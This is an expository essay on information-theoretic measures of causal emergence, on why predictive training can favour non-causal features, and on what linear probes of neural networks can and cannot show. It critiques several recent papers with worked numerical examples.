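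The measurements use mutual information, written I(A; B), the number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. When two sources predict a target, part of the information may be redundant, because either source would supply it, and part may be unique to one source. The rest is synergistic, available only from the two together. In *Greater than the parts*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) give the example of eyesight, where either eye can detect colour but stereoscopic depth requires both.

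Rosas and colleagues define causal emergence as occurring when a feature V has information about the system's future that no single part has. They prove that a system has such a feature if and only if its parts have synergistic information about their joint future. They distinguish two kinds of emergence by what V predicts. In downward causation, V predicts the future of an individual part better than the parts do separately. In causal decoupling, V has this kind of advantage in predicting its own future or that of another collective property. A purely decoupled feature has no such advantage in predicting any individual part.

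Estimating synergy directly takes a great deal of data, so Rosas and colleagues offer simpler tests. For a time t and a later time t′,

Ψ = I(V at t; V at t′) − Σ I(Xʲ at t; V at t′), summed over the parts j

Γ = the largest value of I(V at t; Xʲ at t′) for any part j.

If Ψ is positive, V is causally emergent. If Ψ is positive and Γ is zero, V is causally decoupled. A negative Ψ is inconclusive, because the sum counts information shared by several parts once for each part.

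Neither formula refers to an intervention. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that with observational data causality "ought to be understood in the Granger sense, i.e. as predictive ability". The economist Clive Granger proposed that one time series causes another if its past improves forecasts of the second series beyond those based on the second's own past. By this standard, a falling barometer could count as a cause of storms if nobody had recorded the air pressure.

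### One set of statistics, two mechanisms

The clearest example of decoupling in *Reconciling emergences* is a row of random bits. V, their parity, records whether the number of 1s is even or odd. At each step the parity stays the same with some probability, here 0.9, and the new bits are otherwise random.

The parity is even half the time, so its next value has one bit of uncertainty without a forecast. Knowing the current parity reduces this to 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits, so I(V at t; V at t′) ≈ 0.53 bits. A single bit gives no information about the current or next parity, because the remaining bits are as likely to make the total even as odd. The sum in Ψ is therefore zero, and Ψ ≈ 0.53 bits. The current parity also gives no information about any individual bit at the next step, so Γ = 0. Parity is therefore perfectly decoupled under the definition. Rosas and colleagues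 compare such a feature to a "statistical ghost" that persists without influencing any individual part or being influenced by one.

At least two mechanisms could produce these numbers. In a parity-driven system, the machine computes the parity of the current bits and draws new bits that have the same parity with probability 0.9. In a hidden-bit system, an unrecorded bit keeps its value from one step to the next with probability 0.9 and sets the parity of the visible bits at every step. The two systems generate the same sequences with the same probabilities, so no amount of passive recording can distinguish them. Suppose someone now flips one visible bit when the parity is even.

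| Quantity | Parity-driven system | Hidden-bit system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ψ | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Γ | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that the next parity is even, if left alone | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the next parity is even, after one bit is flipped | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the hidden-bit system, the correlation between parity and its own future is spurious because the hidden bit is a confounder. The bit strings fall into two classes, even and odd, when they are observed, but into only one causal class when they are set by intervention. In the parity-driven system, parity causes the next parity, and so does every bit. Each bit has zero mutual information with the next parity, yet flipping it while holding the others fixed changes the chance of an even result from 0.9 to 0.1. Parity is therefore decoupled from the individual bits for prediction, even though intervening on any of them affects it.

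Even an experiment could miss this effect. If someone set one bit at random and let the others vary, the next parity would be even half the time, whichever value the bit took. The effect would appear only if the experimenter compared cases in which the other bits were the same.

### Gliders and a macaque's wrist

Rosas and colleagues applied their tests to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule based on their neighbours. Some patterns, called particles, hold together and may travel across the grid. They set two particles on a collision course on a 15 × 15 board, varied the particles' types and positions, and ran the rule for 1,000 steps. They used V to record which types of particle were present, but not where they were.

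Rosas and colleagues found Ψ = 0.58 and Γ = 0.009. The particle types at the start gave 0.99 bits of information about the types at the end. Subtracting Ψ leaves 0.41 bits as the total for the 225 cells taken singly, or about 0.002 bits per cell. Rosas and colleagues conclude that particles are emergent and may be decoupled from the cells. Some of this contrast comes from the set-up. The starting positions varied and V ignores position, so one would expect the particle types to give little information about any particular cell.

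Particles can carry little information about single cells and still be sensitive to changes in them. The best-known particle, the glider, consists of five cells and moves diagonally. Removing the cell at its tip in one of its phases makes the remaining four settle within three steps into a stationary pattern called a "beehive". That cell is a cause of what happens to the glider, although its state would hardly help predict the outcome of a collision.

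The second result uses recordings made by 64 electrodes on the surface of a macaque's brain while the animal reached for things. The position of its wrist could not serve as V because it is not a function of the electrode signals and so isn't supervenient on them. Rosas and colleagues instead trained a decoder to estimate the wrist's position from the signals and used the decoder's output as V. Over an interval of 8 milliseconds they found Ψ = 1.275 and Γ = 0.049, and the test for emergence remained positive for intervals up to about 0.2 seconds.

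In this study, V at t and V at t′ are both outputs of the same trained decoder. The decoder's estimate predicts its own later value much better than the separate electrodes do. This result concerns information that someone can extract from the brain. The study included no intervention to test whether anything in the brain uses that combination of signals to move the arm.

A positive Ψ with a small Γ is not enough to show that the parts interact. Suppose 64 channels drift slowly and independently of one another, each following a normal distribution and having a correlation of 0.99 with its own value one step earlier. Let V be their average. V gives 2.83 bits of information about its own next value, while each channel gives only 0.011 bits about that value, so Ψ = 2.83 − 64 × 0.011 ≈ 2.1 and Γ ≈ 0.011. By the test, V is emergent and almost decoupled, even though it is only an average of independent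 channels and a push to any channel moves it by a 64th of the push. Real electrodes pick up overlapping signals, which tends to lower Ψ, so this example doesn't explain the macaque result.

### When the causal reading is earned

Mediano and colleagues answer the charge that their theory is merely about prediction. All its quantities depend on the joint distribution of the system's present and future states, and the theory can be applied whatever the source of that distribution. If the transition probabilities are the ones that would hold under do(X = x), and the system meets a few other conditions, the results are causal in the interventionist sense. If the distribution comes from observation, the results are causal in Granger's sense. Hidden variables make the two differ, so Mediano and colleagues regard the problem as a limit of measurement, not of the formalism.

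This defence supports many of the claims one might want to make. The rule of the Game of Life is known completely, so its transition probabilities are interventional, as are those of any simulation whose full state can be set and rerun. In the parity-driven system, changing the parity does change the next parity. We can distinguish this system from its hidden-bit twin because we know the mechanism, which cannot be determined from any value of Ψ.

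The defence doesn't extend as easily to claims that a part has *no* influence. Mediano and colleagues also list faithfulness among the conditions for reading decoupling causally. The parity-driven system, the model example of causal decoupling, violates this condition because every bit affects the next parity but no single bit is correlated with it.

This also holds approximately when the bits are biased, so we can't dismiss it as an exact coincidence using theorems about measure zero. Suppose that each of ten bits is independently 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. The probability that any nine of them have even parity is still within one in a million of 1/2, so the tenth bit on its own remains useless for prediction with any realistic amount of data.

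The results also depend on what one counts as a part. We can describe the same row of bits just as completely by its parity and all the bits except the last. Parity is then a part, it carries 0.53 bits of information about its own future, and Ψ falls to zero. Mediano and colleagues, who give a similar example, consider this a feature of the theory, because a claim about wholes and parts ought to change if the parts do. That is reasonable, but the machine is the same under both descriptions, and flipping one of its bits has the same consequences. Anyone applying the measure to a neural network has to decide whether the parts are individual neurons or some other set of directions in the activations, and the result may depend on that choice.

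### Levels that explain themselves

Some large-scale descriptions are self-contained. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on what individual electrons do. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defines two versions of this property for a macroscopic process Z computed from a microscopic process X.

Z is informationally closed if the past of the microscopic process X doesn't improve forecasts of Z beyond what the past of Z already allows. The definition of causal closure applies the grouping of computational mechanics twice. It groups the histories of Z, and separately the histories of X, by what they imply for the future of Z. Z is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one, which means that every microscopic difference that matters to Z is already visible in Z.

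*Software in the natural world* proves that causal closure and informational closure are equivalent. The paper describes this as surprising, since causal closure requires the structure of the groups to match, while informational closure only compares amounts of information. But both are defined by conditional probabilities of the future given the past, so the theorem relates two properties of prediction. The paper warns that causal closure provides "counterfactual guarantees" only if the system is fully observed, and that otherwise it is causal in Granger's sense.

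When the whole system is observed, the guarantee means that an engineer can control c by setting a and b, however the hardware realises them. When part of the system is hidden, causal closure may not imply any such control. In both parity systems, the visible bits add nothing to a forecast based on parity, so parity is causally closed in each, but in the hidden-bit system setting the parity has no effect on the future. The paper points out that pure noise, where each value is independent of the last, is also causally closed despite having "no real causal structure". It therefore adds a classification of levels by the computation they perform, which groups such noise with a process that never changes.

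### Hoel's interventionist measure

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues had already defined causal emergence in terms of interventions. Their measure, effective information, is the mutual information between a system's present and future when an experimenter sets the present to each possible state equally often. Unlike Ψ, effective information distinguishes the parity-driven system from the hidden-bit system. When all the visible bits are set at random, effective information about the next parity is 0.53 bits in the parity-driven system and zero in the hidden-bit system.

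In Hoel's theory, a coarse description emerges if it has more effective information than the detailed one. For example, a system might have eight states, where the first seven lead at random to one another and the eighth always leads to itself. The detailed description has just over half a bit of effective information. Merging the first seven states leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself, and raises the effective information to one bit. This merger is harmless because the seven states have identical effects.

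Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, show that the measure also recommends mergers that aren't harmless. In one of their examples, a system has these transition probabilities:

| State set now | Next state 1 | Next state 2 | Next state 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

States 1 and 2 have clearly different effects, but merging them raises effective information from 0.6787 to 0.6788, so the theory requires merging them. Setting the merged state is then ambiguous, like intervening on total cholesterol, because the effect depends on which of the two states is produced. Hoel resolves the ambiguity by averaging the two states' effects with equal weight. Eberhardt and Lee call this choice ad hoc because nothing in the system implies that the two states should be equally common.

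They also find that the result can depend on the order of operations. For another three-state system, merging states first and then following the system for two steps gives a description with two states, while following it for two steps first keeps all three. The large-scale causes therefore vary with how often someone measures the system. Eberhardt and Lee trace both problems to the uniform distribution of interventions, which the theory imposes from outside. Rosas and colleagues similarly object that the measure may count transitions the system never makes. Eberhardt and Lee propose using only the probabilities P(Y | do(X = x)) and merging states whose effects are the same or nearly so, as causal feature learning does.

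In *Consilience in Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2025) have since compared more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields and report that causal emergence appears across them. This is good evidence against the view that emergence is an artefact of one formula, but a merged state whose members have different effects is still ambiguous, whichever measure was used to choose the merger.

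### Estimators from 2026

*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) makes the predictive measure Ψ more sensitive by correcting its double counting. If ten birds all carry the same information about where the flock is going, the original formula subtracts it ten times, when once would be enough. The first correction adds back the nine extra copies, and later ones deal with information that smaller groups share.

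The correction makes a large difference in orderly groups. For simulated birds that circle in a tight formation, it raises the average Ψ for the centre of mass from −1.39 to 0.66. For schools of ten real fish, it raises Ψ from −0.01 to 0.98, clearly indicating emergence where there had appeared to be none. With all the corrections applied, the tight formation scores higher than the looser, more lifelike flock, which had scored highest on the original measure. Birds that avoid one another so strongly that they move almost at random also score above zero, at 0.34, much as the average of independent channels does. Sas and colleagues say that measures of this kind capture statistical dependence, not causal mechanisms.

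Others have begun to apply the measures to trained AI systems. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) studies reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a reward, and reports that causal emergence predicts their final reward. Such a measure could help forecast which training runs will succeed, but testing whether emergence contributes to their success would require changing it during training and seeing whether the reward also changed.

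Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, return to interventions and define synergy as the effective information of all the sources together minus the sum of the effective information of each source alone. The experimenter sets the sources independently, so no two of them carry the same information, which removes the double counting. This synergy is 0.53 bits in the parity-driven system and zero in the hidden-bit system.

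To use the method on real data, they train a network to forecast the system and then intervene on the network's inputs. They do this with records from air-quality monitoring stations, and present the method as a way to analyse such models, not to infer causes directly from observations. The distinction matters because a network trained on records from the hidden-bit system would learn that parity persists with probability 0.9. Setting its inputs at random would then yield 0.53 bits of synergy. That result would be correct for the network, but setting the real bits would not affect the next parity.

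## Why training for prediction can favour variables other than the causes sought

Training on records from the hidden-bit system can't reveal that parity has no effect there, because of what a predictive loss measures. It is the average penalty for a model's forecasts on the training data:

L(f) = average of ℓ(Y, f(X)) over pairs (X, Y) drawn from P(X, Y).

Here f(X) is the forecast, Y is the outcome and ℓ is a penalty such as the squared error. The formula depends only on the observed distribution, not on interventions, so a model has the same loss under any two mechanisms that produce the same observations. Any feature that improves the forecast lowers the loss, whether it is a cause of Y, an effect of Y or a spurious correlate. This is why the most accurate classifier in the two-bars example could ignore the only bar that mattered.

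### Which of two good predictors a network learns

Often several features predict the outcome equally well, and the loss is then the same whichever one the network uses. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied this case in *What shapes feature representations?*, using generated pictures of objects with a shape, a texture and a colour. They trained image classifiers on sets in which two of these features each determined the label, then trained linear probes to read each feature from the classifiers' activations.

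One of the two features was always much easier to read than the other. When colour and shape were both perfect predictors, the probes recovered colour almost perfectly from one of the networks. They recovered shape less well, and at some layers less well than from an untrained network. When shape and texture were both perfect predictors, shape was easier to read. This order matched the order before training, when colour was the easiest for a probe to read and texture the hardest.

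An easy feature can even displace a more predictive one. In another experiment, the inputs were strings of 32 bits. A single linear layer could extract one feature but not the other, which required an exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two conditions holds). The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time, but networks sometimes suppressed it in favour of the less reliable easy feature.

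These results show what a probe can read from a network, which doesn't prove that the network uses it. But they suggest that whether a network learns a feature depends on how much the feature improves the forecast and how easily the network can compute it. Neither depends on whether the feature is a cause. If people labelled objects by shape, and each shape happened to come in its own colour, a network could learn to predict the labels from colour.

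### Scoring a feature by sufficiency and necessity

To select for causes, a training method needs a score that refers to interventions. Wang and Jordan take theirs from Pearl's work on the probabilities of causation. Write Y(Z = z) for the label an example would have had if someone had set its feature Z to z. For a feature and a label that are each either present (1) or absent (0), the definitions are

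probability of sufficiency = P(Y(Z = 1) = 1 | Z = 0, Y = 0)

probability of necessity = P(Y(Z = 0) = 0 | Z = 1, Y = 1)

probability of both = P(Y(Z = 1) = 1 and Y(Z = 0) = 0).

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding a feature to an example with neither the feature nor the label would produce the label. Wang and Jordan use it to measure whether a representation is non-spurious. In their photographs of dogs, the dog's face scores high and grass scores close to zero, no matter how well grass predicts the label.

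The probability of necessity is the chance that, in an example with both the feature and the label, removing the feature would also remove the label. Wang and Jordan use it to measure efficiency, meaning the absence of redundant detail. Their example of an inefficient feature is "dog's face and four legs". Removing one leg removes this feature, but the annotator would still label the image "dog".

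These definitions compare two versions of the same example, only one of which ever exists, so even a perfect experiment may not determine them. Suppose an experimenter sets a feature at random, and the label appears in 80% of examples with the feature and 30% of examples without it. The feature might produce the label in 50% of examples, while another 30% have the label either way and 20% never have it. But it might instead produce the label in 70% of examples and prevent it in 20%, with the remaining 10% having it either way. Both populations fit the experiment, so the probability of both sufficiency and necessity could be 0.5 or 0.7. Wang and Jordan prove that it is at least

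P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 0)),

which is 0.5 here, with equality if the feature never prevents the label. Their training method searches for representations with a high lower bound. In their tests on images and text, it found non-spurious features more often than standard methods did. It can estimate the bound from ordinary labelled data only because they assume that nothing except the input influences the label.

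Wang and Jordan point out that the scores depend on the population of images, and that a representation that scores well may not predict well after the population changes. For example, a dog's face is necessary for the label "dog" if most of the photographs without one show cats, but not if most show a dog looking away from the camera, since annotators will still label those "dog".

### A claimed impossibility theorem

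Liu (2026), in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, makes a much stronger claim, that the predictive objective itself steers a network away from the causes of a system's behaviour. Liu divides the world into a "system", the part that a modeller cares about, and an "environment", which is everything else. In the main example each is a single number, s or e, and they change as follows:

next s = 0.05 s − 0.90 e + noise with variance 0.05

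next e = 0.98 e + noise with variance 0.10.

An encoder compresses the two numbers into one, y = w₁s + w₂e, where w₁² + w₂² = 1. A second component forecasts the next value of y from the current one, and the loss is the mean squared error of the best linear forecast. If ρ is the correlation between successive values of y, Liu's formula for the loss is equivalent to

R = Var(y) × (1 − ρ²).

Liu proves that for some stable systems, every linear encoder with the lowest loss differs from the encoder that reads only s, and gives e more weight than s. In the example, Liu finds a lowest loss of 0.074, at an angle of 43.7° from the system axis, compared with 0.174 for the encoder that reads only s. A corollary is that larger models can't fix this, because adding encoders to a class never raises the lowest loss available in it.

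The formula shows that an encoder can achieve a low loss by making y predictable or by making y small. Solving the two equations for the long-run variances and correlations shows which happens in the example. These calculations reproduce Liu's losses, but the correlations and the last row aren't in the paper.

| Encoder | Weight on s | Weight on e | Variance of y | Correlation with next y | Loss |
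| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System only | 1 | 0 | 2.31 | 0.96 | 0.174 |
| Environment only | 0 | 1 | 2.53 | 0.98 | 0.100 |
| Lowest loss | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.074 | 0.04 | 0.074 |
| Highest correlation | 0.48 | −0.88 | 4.44 | 0.987 | 0.117 |

At the reported optimum, the forecast removes only about 0.2% of the variance of y, so the encoder predicts almost nothing. It still has the lowest loss because s and e nearly cancel when added, so even a poor forecast has a small error. Liu notices that this direction also has the smallest variance, but takes the coincidence as a reason why a complexity penalty wouldn't help. The optimum also gives slightly more weight to the system than to the environment, so the example doesn't satisfy the theorem's own inequality. The theorem is still true, because it holds whenever s and e don't interact and e has less noise, but that case is much less surprising.

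A loss that depends on the size of y also depends on the units of measurement. If we recorded the environment in units ten times as large, its values would be a tenth as large, and the loss of the environment-only encoder would fall from 0.100 to 0.001, though the forecast would be no better. The environment-only encoder's loss equals the variance of its noise whether e keeps 98% of its value at each step or 30%, so slowness does not affect it, although Liu attributes the gap to environments that are slower or less noisy than the system.

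Part of the claim still holds when tested with correlation, which is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on the size of y. The encoder that maximises the correlation gives the environment about 1.8 times as much weight as the system, so the most predictable combination in this example is mostly environment.

It doesn't follow that the encoder has missed the causes. According to the first equation, raising e by one unit lowers the next value of s by 0.90, while raising s by one unit raises it by only 0.05. The environment is by far the stronger cause of what the system does next. Liu measures "causal fidelity" as the share of an encoder's sensitivity that goes to s:

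fidelity = |∂y/∂s| / (|∂y/∂s| + |∂y/∂e|).

The present state determines the next value of s through exactly 0.05 s − 0.90 e, but an encoder that computed this combination would have a fidelity of about 0.05 out of 1. Liu finds that the best encoder for forecasting s lies almost in the pure-environment direction. This encoder gets the causes of s right, although Liu describes the result as a failure "in its sharpest form". "Causal fidelity" therefore measures how heavily an encoder weights a subsystem chosen by the modeller, and a predictive loss on the whole state does not depend on that choice.

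### Liu's neural networks

Liu also trained neural encoders on 539 systems of the same kind, with five runs on each (2,695 runs). The mean fidelity was 0.49, and only 2.5% of runs exceeded 0.70. Liu concludes that the encoders track the environment rather than the system. But by the paper's definition, a fidelity near 0.5 means that an encoder is about equally sensitive to both. Only 0.6% of runs fell below 0.30.

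The networks' average loss was 99.3% lower than the best linear encoder's, which Liu interprets as much better prediction. Liu restricted the linear encoders to weights of unit length but describes no similar limit on the networks. Without one, a network could get the same reduction by shrinking its output to a twelfth of the size. A network that mostly learned to shrink its output might also keep the roughly equal sensitivities of its random starting weights, which would explain a mean near 0.5. The description of the runs is also inconsistent, because the systems Liu lists with the highest and lowest fidelity all break the paper's stated rule for including a system.

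In a further test with 10, 50 or 100 environment variables, Liu reports that the fidelity of the best linear encoder fell to about 10⁻⁸, meaning that it ignored the system completely. This can't be correct for all the settings in the paper. When the coupling between system and environment is only 0.10, s has a variance of at most about 0.055, and an encoder that reads only s can't have a loss greater than that variance. The environment variables are independent and each has noise with variance 0.10, so an encoder that reads only the environment has a loss of at least 0.10. The best encoder in these settings must therefore give some weight to the system.

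The last experiment used a simulated oscillator driven by a slowly varying environment. Liu trained 51 small recurrent networks to predict both the oscillator and the environment, and 49 to predict only the oscillator. Liu called a network environment-dominant if the highest correlation between any hidden unit and the environment exceeded the highest between any hidden unit and the oscillator. Of the networks that predicted both, 28 (55%) were environment-dominant, compared with 12 (24%) of those that predicted only the oscillator.

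The difference is statistically significant but tiny. In both groups the ratio of the two correlations was almost always between 0.99 and 1.05. With a threshold of 1.05, the counts fall to 1 of 51 and 0 of 49. Liu calls the signal "weak" in the supplement and relies instead on what happened when the environment changed. When its damping was tripled and its noise doubled, the median error of the networks that predicted both grew by a factor of 1.82, while that of the others was unchanged (a factor of 1.00).

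However, perfect forecasters would show almost the same pattern. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 for the oscillator and 0.2 for the environment, and the change raises the latter to 0.4. If the error counts both outputs, as the training loss did, the smallest possible error grows by a factor of

(0.3² + 0.4²) / (0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.25 / 0.13 ≈ 1.92.

The smallest possible error doesn't change for a network that predicts only the oscillator. The other group also had to forecast a quantity that had become noisier, so the reported inflation isn't evidence that this group learned a more fragile representation.

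### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Planetary motion provides a better-controlled example, since its causal law is well established. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect, and it generated long orbits accurately.

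They then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's mechanics. They trained it further on a small number of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet, reasoning that a network organised around Newton's law should learn this easily. Its predictions were poor. When they searched for the formula that best described the predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, and in another it depended on the sine of the distance. As a control, they gave a model the true masses, velocities and relative positions, and the same search recovered the correct law every time.

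Prediction didn't require the force law because the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a fixed ellipse. Anyone who has seen enough of an ellipse can continue it, as Kepler could before Newton explained why planets follow ellipses. Continuing the ellipse and applying the force law give different forecasts only if something disturbs the planet. After a collision, an ellipse fitted to the earlier positions is wrong, while the force law still holds. The training data contained no collisions, so relying on ellipses would not have increased a network's training error.

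In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) followed this up by changing how the network received its data. The original network had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and learned a separate vector for each bin, with no built-in information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it had only partly learned the layout of space, so it was unlikely to be able to compute distances. They therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise to its training inputs to keep its errors from building up, and varied how many past positions it received.

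| Positions visible | R² for reading the force | R² for reading the shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The version that saw 100 positions made more accurate forecasts, apparently because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A designer who judged the two networks by forecast error would choose the one in which the force is harder to read. The force became easy to read only when the researchers removed the information needed to fit an ellipse.

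This evidence comes from linear probes, which can be expected to succeed when the network's inputs are the current and previous positions. Over a short step, the next position is roughly twice the current position minus the previous one, plus a term proportional to the force. If the network forecasts the next position accurately and retains both inputs, a probe can recover the force by subtraction, however the network arrived at the forecast.

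Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on the board game Othello, where different boards can allow the same next moves. When they trained a network further to output the board, it often produced the wrong board, but one with the right set of legal moves. On new tasks, the networks treated two different boards more alike if both allowed the same moves. This resembles an observational partition, in that the networks group boards by what they imply about the next move and partly lose other differences.

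Neither result rules out that a network represents forces or boards. The test measures how a network adapts to a new task, and a network might represent the board without using that representation for the task. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that the question should be settled by examining the inside of the network rather than its accuracy. Their example is a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table. Few people would say that such a program has a model of the game.

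### When good performance does require a causal model

The orbit networks did not need to learn the causal law because they only had to perform well under their training conditions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must learn a causal model to perform well when conditions vary enough. In the paper's setup, an agent makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Someone may intervene on any variable in the environment, and the agent knows which intervention has occurred. The agent's regret is the best possible expected utility minus its own.

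Richens and Everitt show that if the agent has zero regret under every such intervention and every random mixture of them, its decisions almost always determine the complete causal model of the variables that affect its utility. This model includes the graph and all the probabilities, even for variables the agent can't see. If the regret is small but not zero, the decisions determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to keep regret low.

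The proof finds the interventions at which the agent switches its decision. As a simplified example, suppose an agent bets on whether a machine will fail, and gains the same amount for either kind of correct bet. We want to know p, the probability of failure if someone sets a valve to "open". We tell the agent that with probability q someone will open the valve, and that otherwise someone will prevent the failure directly. The overall chance of failure is then qp, so a perfect agent switches its bet when qp = 1/2. If it switches at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8. We learn this causal probability from the agent's bets, without observing the machine.

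Correlations alone aren't enough for such an agent. A forecaster who knew only how often each barometer reading precedes a storm would not know to ignore the reading if someone had fixed the needle in place.

The theorem's assumptions are strong. The agent must perform well under interventions on every relevant variable, and its decision must not affect the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect the second assumption can be relaxed. Like the theorems about faithfulness and coarsening, this one also has a measure-zero set of exceptions. For example, a variable that changes only an outcome's spread and not its average may never affect the best decision, and the agent's choices then carry no information about it.

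"Learning a causal model" here means that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices, not that any identifiable part of the agent represents it. The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary training produces such an agent. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data don't determine the causal structure, no training method can achieve low regret under all the interventions. Their result is compatible with the orbit experiments, because a network that makes excellent forecasts for undisturbed planets has met only a small part of the theorem's requirement.

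### Whether causal features transfer better

People often conclude from this kind of theory that a model restricted to causal features should hold up better in a new place or population. This conclusion rests on a mathematical worst-case guarantee. If a model uses all the direct causes of an outcome, and those causes keep producing the outcome in the same way, no disturbance of the inputs, however large, can invalidate the relationship the model has learned. Any other model may do worse under some disturbance.

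In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this question on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on some groups of people and tested them on others. They used existing research to choose the features that almost certainly influence the outcome. For diabetes, these included education and past smoking, but not high blood pressure or heart disease, which diabetes makes more likely.

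In all 16 tasks, models trained on every available feature were more accurate than models trained only on the causal features, both in the original groups and in new ones. Their accuracy also fell no more in the new groups than that of the causal models. Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in the new groups. Training methods designed to find stable causal relationships gave no advantage.

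The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the strict causal sets were often very small. In two tasks based on intensive-care records, Nastl and Hardt chose 5 causal features out of 7,491. A broader set of plausible causes predicted better than the strict set, but not as well as all the features together. They claim to have shown only that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like these, not to have refuted the theory.

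Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examined which relationships had changed between the groups in three datasets. Many of the features labelled causal had the relationships that changed most, while the relationships for many of the other features hardly changed. In the income data, place of birth and race were labelled causal, but their relationship with income differed considerably between groups. Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the labels were wrong or there were unmeasured confounders. In either case, the guarantee wouldn't apply, and the full models could have relied on stable non-causal features.

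They add a simulation in which the causal model wins. The outcome is y = ax + s(b·r) + noise, where x is the causal feature, r is a set of other features and s controls the strength of their relationship with y. During training s = 1. If s is still 1 in the test, the model that uses all the features is better, but if s changes to −1, the model that uses only x is better. A simple version shows where the advantage changes hands. With a single extra feature that has variance 1 and b = 1, and noise of variance 1, the expected squared errors are

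all features: 1 + (1 − s)²

causal feature only: 1 + s².

These are equal at s = 1/2, so the extra feature is worth using until its relationship with the outcome drops below half its original strength. Nastl and Hardt's simulations likewise required a strong shift before causal features did best. In the simulation by Machlanski and colleagues, however, r enters the formula for y in the same way as x does, so r could just as well be a cause whose effect changes. The simulation shows that relying on an unstable relationship can harm prediction, whether or not that relationship is causal.

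*When Shift Happens* (2025) tests whether full models do well on such benchmarks only because most of their features are causes. It uses artificial data with 50 features, varying how many are causes of the outcome and how many are effects. Standard methods still performed well when effects were included, although no method was best in every setting.

Good performance in a new population therefore shows that a relationship is stable, but not that it is causal. High blood pressure may help a model identify people with diabetes in every country where it is tested, even if only because diabetes raises blood pressure.

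## Information a probe can read that the network does not use

A probe is also a predictive model, trained on a network's activations instead of patients' records, so its accuracy alone does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads.

### What a probe measures

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a language model represents the tense of a sentence. The usual procedure has four steps:

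1. Run the network on sentences with known tense, and record the activation vector h at the chosen layer.
2. Fit a classifier that predicts the tense from h. A linear probe computes P(past | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ turns any number into a probability, and the fitting adjusts only w and b.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on sentences left out of the fitting.
4. Compare this with the accuracy of always guessing the most common tense.

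If the probe does much better than guessing, tense is decodable at the chosen layer. But the probe's accuracy would be the same if the researcher deleted every later layer, so it doesn't directly show that the network uses tense. High accuracy may still be indirect evidence of use, since training might have made tense easy to read because later layers need it, but there are several other explanations.

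Low probe accuracy is also ambiguous, because information can be present without being linearly decodable (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). For example, if a network recorded a property as the exclusive-or of two numbers, a linear probe could do no better than chance, while a slightly more complex one could read it perfectly.

According to Barez and colleagues, researchers used probes to catalogue a great deal of linguistic information in networks, mostly between 2016 and 2019. Much of the later work has tried to work out what such a catalogue shows.

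### How unused information becomes readable

A probe can succeed because of a correlation in its own dataset. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, to distinguish two kinds of written problem. One kind describes a walk and asks whether it ends where it began, and the other asks for the value of a logical expression. The probe was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to vocabulary. The walks contain words such as "left" and "forward", and the expressions contain "True" and "and", so the probe didn't need any representation of space.

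Information can also be left over from earlier training or computation. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. They then probed the networks with sentences in both tenses, where guessing would be right half the time. In one design, the probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

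Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. With random initial vectors, accuracy in this design fell to between 61% and 64%, but it was still about the same whether or not tense varied in the training sentences. In an artificial version of the task, the researchers inserted an irrelevant letter into half the strings at random, and a probe could still detect the letter well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this useless information, which suggests that training puts little pressure on a network with spare capacity to discard it.

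In a transformer, information can also remain where it can no longer affect the answer. Each position in the input has its own activation vector, and only the attention layers move information between positions. After the last attention layer, information at a position can affect the answer only if the network computes its answer from that position.

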